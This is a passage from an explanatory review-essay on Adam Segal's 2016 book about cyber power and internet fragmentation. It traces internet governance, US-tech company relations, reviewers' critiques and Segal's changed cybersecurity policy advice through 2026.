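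The UN has not taken over running the internet, though. When the Commerce Department gave up its oversight of ICANN, responsibility passed to a community of companies, engineers, governments and campaign groups. Segal had said a few months earlier that it was too soon to know whether such a complicated arrangement would work. It has survived for a decade. In December 2025, the General Assembly reaffirmed the role of people outside government in running the internet and made permanent the Internet Governance Forum, where they meet officials.

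### Is the global internet over?

Segal directed two task forces on these questions for the Council on Foreign Relations, nine years apart. The first, chaired by former IBM head Samuel Palmisano and former director of national intelligence John Negroponte, published *Defending an Open, Global, Secure, and Resilient Internet* in 2013. Its members already saw a danger that the internet would break into national networks. According to the council's *Future of Internet Governance*, they thought the United States could still preserve an open internet if it first got its own policies in order.

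The second task force said in 2022 that "the era of the global internet is over" and that Washington could not stop or reverse the internet's fragmentation. It wanted the United States to settle for a trusted network among friendly countries. This closely matches the book's forecast, but Segal wrote the report, so it is not independent confirmation. It does show that more than twenty specialists from business, government and universities were willing to endorse his general view.

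Segal compared the two reports and found similar recommendations but very different expectations. The first group, which wrote before the Snowden leaks, was confident that government and companies would work together. It did not see the danger that foreign influence operations posed to democracies, and it thought of China mainly as a thief of business secrets and a censor at home. Nine years later, he felt a sense of "lost possibility and influence".

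Jason Pielemeier, who runs the Global Network Initiative, an online human rights group, and Chris Riley, a former State Department official, objected strongly. Their *In Defense of the Global, Open Internet* (2022) argued that the task force risked bringing about the division it described. They said most governments had not yet chosen between an open internet and an authoritarian one. If Washington told them that the open internet was finished, it would make cyber sovereignty look normal and abandon people trying to get around censorship. They also doubted that anyone could sensibly decide which countries belonged in the trusted group. Techdirt's *Can We Save A Truly Global Internet?* agreed, calling an American retreat from the open internet a huge win for Russia and China.

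Pielemeier and Riley disagree with Segal less than it seems. They concede that many of the task force's proposals are compatible with an open internet, and that much of the immediate policy would be the same under either goal. They care about the goal because it affects what undecided governments do and how much help dissidents get. In *The Internet Is Fragmented. What Should the United States Do Now?*, Segal pointed to the poor results of the existing approach. In April 2022 the United States and about sixty partners signed a declaration supporting an open internet, but it was not binding, and Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa did not sign it.

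Pielemeier and Riley also make a technical argument. The internet is tens of thousands of separate networks that use the same protocols, or technical rules. The Internet Protocol gives devices addresses and sets the format in which data travels. The Border Gateway Protocol lets networks share which addresses they can reach, so that data can be routed between them. China and Russia still use both. Their censors block particular traffic on a network that remains connected to everyone else's, so a Chinese factory can still email a German customer. When Ukraine asked ICANN to cut off Russia's domain names in 2022, ICANN refused. By the task force's own figure, international data flows grew about 112-fold between 2008 and 2020, a period when it says the internet was fragmenting.

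This evidence counts against the 2022 slogan more than against the book. At the launch, Richard Haass, then the Council's president, asked whether the internet would become like old European railways, where trains stopped at the border because the tracks had different widths. Segal replied that states were already restoring their borders online, but that he expected information to flow fairly freely. He was too optimistic about Russia. A shared technical network hasn't stopped Russia from blocking Instagram, but it does let people evade many of the barriers and makes them easier to remove later.

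### Less diplomatic influence, more powerful companies

In 2016 Segal presented two trade agreements as tools that the United States and its partners had adapted to the hacked world order. The Trans-Pacific Partnership with Asian and Pacific countries and the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership with Europe were meant to keep data moving across borders and stop governments from forcing companies to store it locally. President Trump withdrew the United States from the Pacific agreement in January 2017, before it took effect. The other eleven members kept most of its digital rules in a successor agreement, which Britain has joined and China has applied to join. The European talks stalled in 2016, and in 2019 the EU declared its negotiating instructions obsolete.

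The United States did put similar rules into agreements with Mexico, Canada and Japan. But in 2023 the Biden administration stopped supporting some of them at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies at home. The US government had spent years telling other governments not to restrict data flows, and was now unsure how far it wanted to bind itself.

The retreat from diplomacy has gone further under Trump. In January 2026 he ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* identifies three that deal with cybersecurity: a European center that studies disinformation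 and similar threats, a forum that helps countries improve their cyber defenses, and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments that opposes censorship and shutdowns. The coalition received formal notice of the withdrawal on February 10 (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026).

The administration said the organizations it was leaving were wasteful, badly run or harmful to American interests and sovereignty. The critic writing for Just Security, a former American official, replied that the cyber defense forum had increased American influence and that countries might now turn to Russia or China for help. He helped found the forum and later led it, so he has a stake in the matter. He acknowledges that the United States remains in many other cyber organizations. But the United States helped found the Freedom Online Coalition, and its departure is a clear sign that it no longer wants to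 lead the cause it championed when Segal was writing.

American companies have meanwhile kept or strengthened their position. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had more than 60 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, the rented computing power that other companies use to run their services, and about 70 percent of the European market. European providers' share in Europe had fallen from 29 percent in 2017 to about 15 percent, despite a decade of talk about digital sovereignty. Gaia-X, which the 2022 task force described as a European alternative to the large American companies, has mostly produced standards and has not become a rival cloud.

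Artificial intelligence has added to this strength, although the American lead over China is narrow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, which Segal co-wrote in July 2026, reports a survey of more than 350 experts. They disagreed about whether the lead would last, with 46 percent expecting only two or three countries or companies to be able to build the most advanced systems in 2035 and 54 percent expecting dozens. More than 80 percent expected the rules for AI to be more fragmented than coherent.

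The State Department treats the companies' success as an argument against digital sovereignty. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg (2026), the department's under secretary for economic affairs, writes that countries copying American clouds and AI models will spend billions on products that are already out of date. He recommends specializing within a group of trusted partners, as the United States did when it bought 5G equipment from allies and concentrated on software. Europe's record in cloud computing suggests he has a point about the cost, but he does not answer the fear that Washington could use other countries' dependence against them. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not cut off its services to the court, but European officials took the episode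 as a warning.

### Washington and Silicon Valley

Whether the companies' dominance counts as American power depends partly on their relations with Washington, which Segal thought were breaking down. Snowden's leaks had embarrassed the companies, but Segal saw their dependence on foreign revenue as the deeper cause. In 2014 Google earned 58 percent of its revenue outside the United States and Facebook 55 percent, and Intel earned more than 80 percent abroad in 2015. In a single quarter, Apple earned about $16 billion of its $74.6 billion in revenue in Greater China. Companies with so many foreign customers had good reason to show that they did not work for the NSA.

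They did so by fighting surveillance demands in court and adding encryption that even they could not break. When the book came out, Apple was refusing an FBI request to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. One entrepreneur told Segal that some large companies would not meet with the administration.

The split between tech companies and the US government did not last. In 2022 Segal wrote that the bad feeling had largely gone and that companies were often working very closely with the government on cyber defense. Amazon and Microsoft helped Ukraine protect its data and networks after Russia invaded. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Tech Firms Shape Geopolitics* (2025), Segal said that almost all the AI companies had recently changed their principles to support American national security. The American Academy in Berlin advertised a talk in which he would describe their relationship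 as "dramatically remade" by competition with China and the industry's growing political influence.

Foreign revenue was less decisive than Segal thought. The companies still earn plenty of it, including about half of total revenue at Google's parent in 2024, but competition with China, military contracts and the hope of lighter regulation pulled them back toward Washington. His argument still holds for some of them. Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, spent much of 2025 lobbying for permission to sell more of them to China, and in December Trump agreed to let it sell a more powerful chip there in return for giving the US government a share of the revenue.

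Governments and companies have also found new things to fight about. In early 2026 the Pentagon broke with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A year earlier, Segal had said he was skeptical that technology companies had become independent powers in world politics. He expected states to reassert authority over them, as China had already done with its own.

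## What did the book advise, and what did reviewers make of it?

Segal doubted that the United States could still get the internet it wanted, so most of his advice was about living with a divided one. At the end of chapter 1, he recommended stronger defenses at home, a working truce between the government and private companies, and a coalition of like-minded countries. He wanted Washington to limit its ambitions but pursue them more assertively. If that worked, he expected information to keep flowing fairly freely "in many parts of the world".

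Segal still held the open internet as a distant goal. At the Council on Foreign Relations event *How States Maneuver in Cyberspace*, he compared it to Obama's aim of a world without nuclear weapons, which nobody expected the president to achieve soon.

### Defense at home

Segal called for new funding for cybersecurity research and development. According to Schmitt's (2016) Wall Street Journal review, *Waging War in Zeros and Ones*, his proposals ranged from the simple to the speculative. They included two-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password, and quantum communication, which might one day make messages almost impossible to intercept.

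Segal admitted that better defenses would not solve the problem. Customers prefer convenient software to safe software, and companies know what extra security will cost but can only guess at the losses it would prevent. Most governments have plenty of money to spend on attacks.

At the Council on Foreign Relations event he also blamed history and the law. The internet's designers built it for a small group of scientists who knew each other and saw no need for security. Software companies then rushed out products to win users, planning to fix flaws later. Their user agreements, which nobody reads, disclaim liability for damage caused by security flaws.

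Segal therefore favored resilience, the ability to contain an attack and recover from it. He also favored "deterrence through denial", which means persuading attackers that they will fail or that getting in will take too much time and effort. Unlike a threat to retaliate, this works even if the victim never learns who the attacker is.

The government also had to decide who was in charge. Officials had argued for twenty years about whether a civilian department should lead, given that most of the expertise was at the NSA. Obama called the Sony attack "cybervandalism", a term that implied no clear policy. Senator John McCain preferred "cyberwar", which would have made the response a job for the military.

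### A truce with the companies

Segal wanted the government and companies to agree on how to share data about attacks. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who reviewed the book for Lawfare, a website on national security law, used the power grid to explain why this matters. Private companies run most of the grid, and the government may have neither access to it nor detailed knowledge of how it works. The companies may not know what threats they face or how to defend against them.

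The two sides had good reasons for not cooperating more. Schmitt reports that Segal lists a lack of trust, worries about legal liability and poorly defined goals. Civil liberties groups also feared that the government would use the shared information against innocent people.

Encryption was harder still, and Segal wrongly expected it to help keep Washington and the technology companies permanently divided. Apple could hardly open its phones to the American police and then refuse the Chinese police. He thought the government could rebuild some trust through smaller improvements, such as fixing its poor purchasing practices and its shortage of technical talent.

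Segal opposed giving companies the legal right to "hack back" against thieves. Some companies wanted that right, and in one survey he cites, more than a third of respondents admitted having already hacked back illegally. He thought that legalizing it would add to the risk of escalation, according to Jeffrey I.

### Friends first

The third recommendation was to agree with friends in Europe and Asia on rules for acceptable behavior online and on how to respond when a country breaks those rules. Segal did not want a treaty, because inspectors could not count malware. Countries had cheated widely even on the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, which he considered a closer model than nuclear agreements.

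Segal put more hope in norms, or shared expectations about what states should not do, though he admitted that progress was slow. Experts meeting at the United Nations had agreed that countries should not attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. At the Council on Foreign Relations event, he called this "a pretty low bar", since countries are not supposed to attack each other in peacetime anyway.

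Diplomats disagreed about whether to negotiate with everyone at once or with friendly countries first. Segal wanted to start with the Europeans and, he hoped, Brazil and India. Together they would decide which attacks governments should answer and which they should leave to companies, and only then turn to China and Russia.

Even close allies found this difficult. NATO had said that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, its promise of collective defense, but would not specify what kind. Segal saw the sense in not telling enemies how far they could go, but wondered whether the ambiguity would eventually do more harm than good. He thought Brazil and India were moving closer to the United States, but neither signed the 2022 declaration on the open internet.

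### What the reviewers valued

Farrell called the book "by far the best" of the many recent ones on cybersecurity. He particularly valued its account of how power works when countries depend on each other economically. In that account, states that can attack through networks dominate those that can't, but even the strongest rely on private companies with customers worldwide.

American surveillance shows how this can backfire. So much of the world's data passed through the United States that Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, called surveillance a "home game". Farrell found Segal persuasive on why Washington did not foresee how much exposure of the surveillance would harm American companies. Policymakers had thought the internet could be open to both American business and American spies.

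Farrell also found the book dispassionate about American interests, although Segal wrote it from an American point of view. Segal acknowledges that other countries see the United States as an exceptionally aggressive power in cyberspace, and Farrell agreed with them. Farrell later co-wrote a book on a related subject, *Underground Empire*, about how the United States turned the world economy into a weapon.

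Strand was less impressed. She thought Segal covered too much ground to analyze it in depth, and she found the structure rather loose. She also found little new evidence, and thought experienced readers would recognize most of the arguments and examples from earlier books. She made an exception for chapter 2, because other authors had paid less attention to what power means in cyberspace and what states think they should do with it. The closing chapter on Brazil surprised her, but she found it useful because it shows that countries friendly to the United States also want digital sovereignty. She praised Segal for describing serious dangers without predicting doom or seeming to lobby for the cybersecurity industry.

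Jeffrey I., a consultant to the NSA, recommended the book to intelligence officers as a primer. He complained that its style was inconsistent, that it needed another edit, and that Segal's assessments of American capabilities seemed to come largely from press reports on leaked documents. But outsiders have few other sources on secret programs, and Jeffrey I. did not say that any of the assessments were wrong. Segal's mistake about the Mandiant report is harder to excuse, because the report was public.

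These reviews suggest the book is more useful to newcomers than to specialists. Segal seems to have had students in mind too, since he recommends it in his teaching notes for undergraduate and graduate courses on international relations and American foreign policy.

Institutional Investor's *For a Cybermilitary, the Next War May Be a Click Away*, published the week before the book came out, gives a misleading account of the book's argument. The reviewer thought Segal's premise was that the next war between world powers would probably involve malware and fake tweets instead of tanks and ground troops. Segal does predict that conflict online will become "more belligerent", but he doesn't say that it will replace other kinds of war. He writes in chapter 1 that "you cannot hold territory in cyberspace" and that the danger of widespread physical destruction is still hypothetical. He also expected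 the United States to make only limited use of cyber weapons, because its conventional forces were stronger than those of most possible opponents. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it hacked satellite modems and sent in tanks on the same morning.

### Doubts about the advice

Farrell expected many readers to find Segal's proposals unambitious. He doubted that Washington could do much to reassure other democracies about surveillance without fundamentally rethinking civil liberties. Legal protections against spying often apply only to a country's own citizens and residents, even though data crosses borders, and Farrell wanted those protections to extend across borders too.

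Later events mostly support him. The EU court rejected the second data agreement in 2020, partly because Europeans had no adequate way to challenge American surveillance. Washington then took a small step toward what Farrell wanted by creating a special court to review their complaints, which helped the third agreement survive its first legal challenge.

Schmitt, who worked at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, was more worried about adversaries. He said that an agreement among allies does not restrain Russia, China or Iran, and that public accusations and a few sanctions had barely slowed them down. To deter them, he argued, the United States had to show that it could do them real harm. But if it did so by revealing a cyber weapon, its opponents could fix the flaw the weapon exploited and make it less effective. Schmitt thought that uncertainty about the consequences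 had so far held the great powers back, but given history, he had little confidence that this would last.

Segal agreed that using a cyber weapon can make it useless. However, Schmitt's dilemma arises only if the punishment has to be a cyberattack, and at the Council on Foreign Relations event Segal explained why other punishments are often better. North Korea had so few computers online that there was little to hit, and a cyberattack might show other rivals what the United States could do. Sanctions don't reveal any secret weapons, and because they are public, they also serve as a warning to other countries.

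The threat of sanctions probably helped produce the 2015 agreement with China, which is some evidence for Segal's view. But the agreement did not hold for long, and Segal himself later lost faith in sanctions on the companies that employ hackers. Schmitt was right to doubt that the measures Washington was using would be enough.

### How the advice changed

In *The Cyber Gap* (2026), Ferren and colleagues propose a much tougher program in four parts:

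- **Find the intruders.** The government would require major technology providers to share information about threats, put sensors on the systems that control physical infrastructure, and set up a national system for sharing warnings in real time.
- **Make hacking costlier for China.** American operations would target Chinese hacking campaigns and the infrastructure behind them. Officials would also seek more court orders to take down hackers' networks, and prepare sanctions, export controls and joint measures with allies.
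- **Make networks easier to defend.** Technology companies would be liable for selling insecure products, critical industries would have to meet minimum security standards, and defenders would use AI to fix software before attackers could exploit it.
- **Rebuild the federal government's capacity.** Agencies would need to hire and keep technical experts and work with every critical industry.

Segal still emphasizes defense. He and his co-authors accept that China will keep finding ways in, but they want to make the United States a much harder target and stop a single intrusion from spreading to thousands of victims. This is close to the deterrence by denial he recommended in 2016.

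Segal's advice has changed most on how to treat companies. In 2016 he wanted them to agree to share information, and a law passed the previous year already encouraged this by protecting companies that did so from certain lawsuits. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Congress has since let that law lapse twice, first for six weeks and again at the end of January 2026, before renewing it in early February until September. Segal and his co-authors would now make sharing compulsory for the major technology providers.

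He has also become more critical of software makers. In 2016 he blamed their user agreements for bad security but saw encouraging signs that the market was changing, partly because new laws made companies disclose breaches. Ten years later he wants the law to hold software makers responsible for insecure products. "We've known that software is shoddy for a long time," he told a Council on Foreign Relations podcast in December 2026.

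His support for offensive operations grew more gradually. The Council on Foreign Relations task force he directed in 2022 already recommended disruptive cyber operations, alongside targeted pressure and "pragmatic norms". In 2026 he and his co-authors wanted to prioritize such operations, but only as a way of "buying time for structural reforms", as he put it in a September article for the Council. They were not endorsing President Trump's approach. Ferren had already criticized the administration in a Council article for planning a strategy centered on offense.

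Some of these changes may not be Segal's own. Ferren helped write the Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which had also called for making software companies liable. *The Cyber Gap* also covers a narrower subject than the book: Chinese threats to American infrastructure. This may be why it gives less attention to a coalition, which was the task force's first recommendation in 2022, and mentions allies mainly as partners in punishing China.

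The new program partly answers Schmitt, because the government can disrupt hackers without revealing its best weapons. In 2025, American investigators removed Chinese malware from more than 4,000 computers by sending it a self-delete command already in its code. In August 2026, they seized platforms that Chinese hackers had used to target NASA and the Federal Reserve. But such operations have not seriously reduced China's capacity to hack.

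It does less to address Farrell's criticism. Compulsory standards and liability are more ambitious than a truce with companies, but none of the four parts is meant to reassure allies about American surveillance. Collecting more information from companies could also revive the civil liberties objections that Farrell described. Segal accepts that some of the proposals would give the government powers that need careful oversight, and that others would be expensive for industry or might provoke Chinese retaliation.

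The fourth part has no close equivalent among the book's three main recommendations. In 2016 Segal worried that government agencies were badly coordinated, but he gave the Obama administration a lot of credit for its work on international rules. He and his co-authors now warn that none of their other proposals can succeed unless Washington first rebuilds its ability to carry them out.
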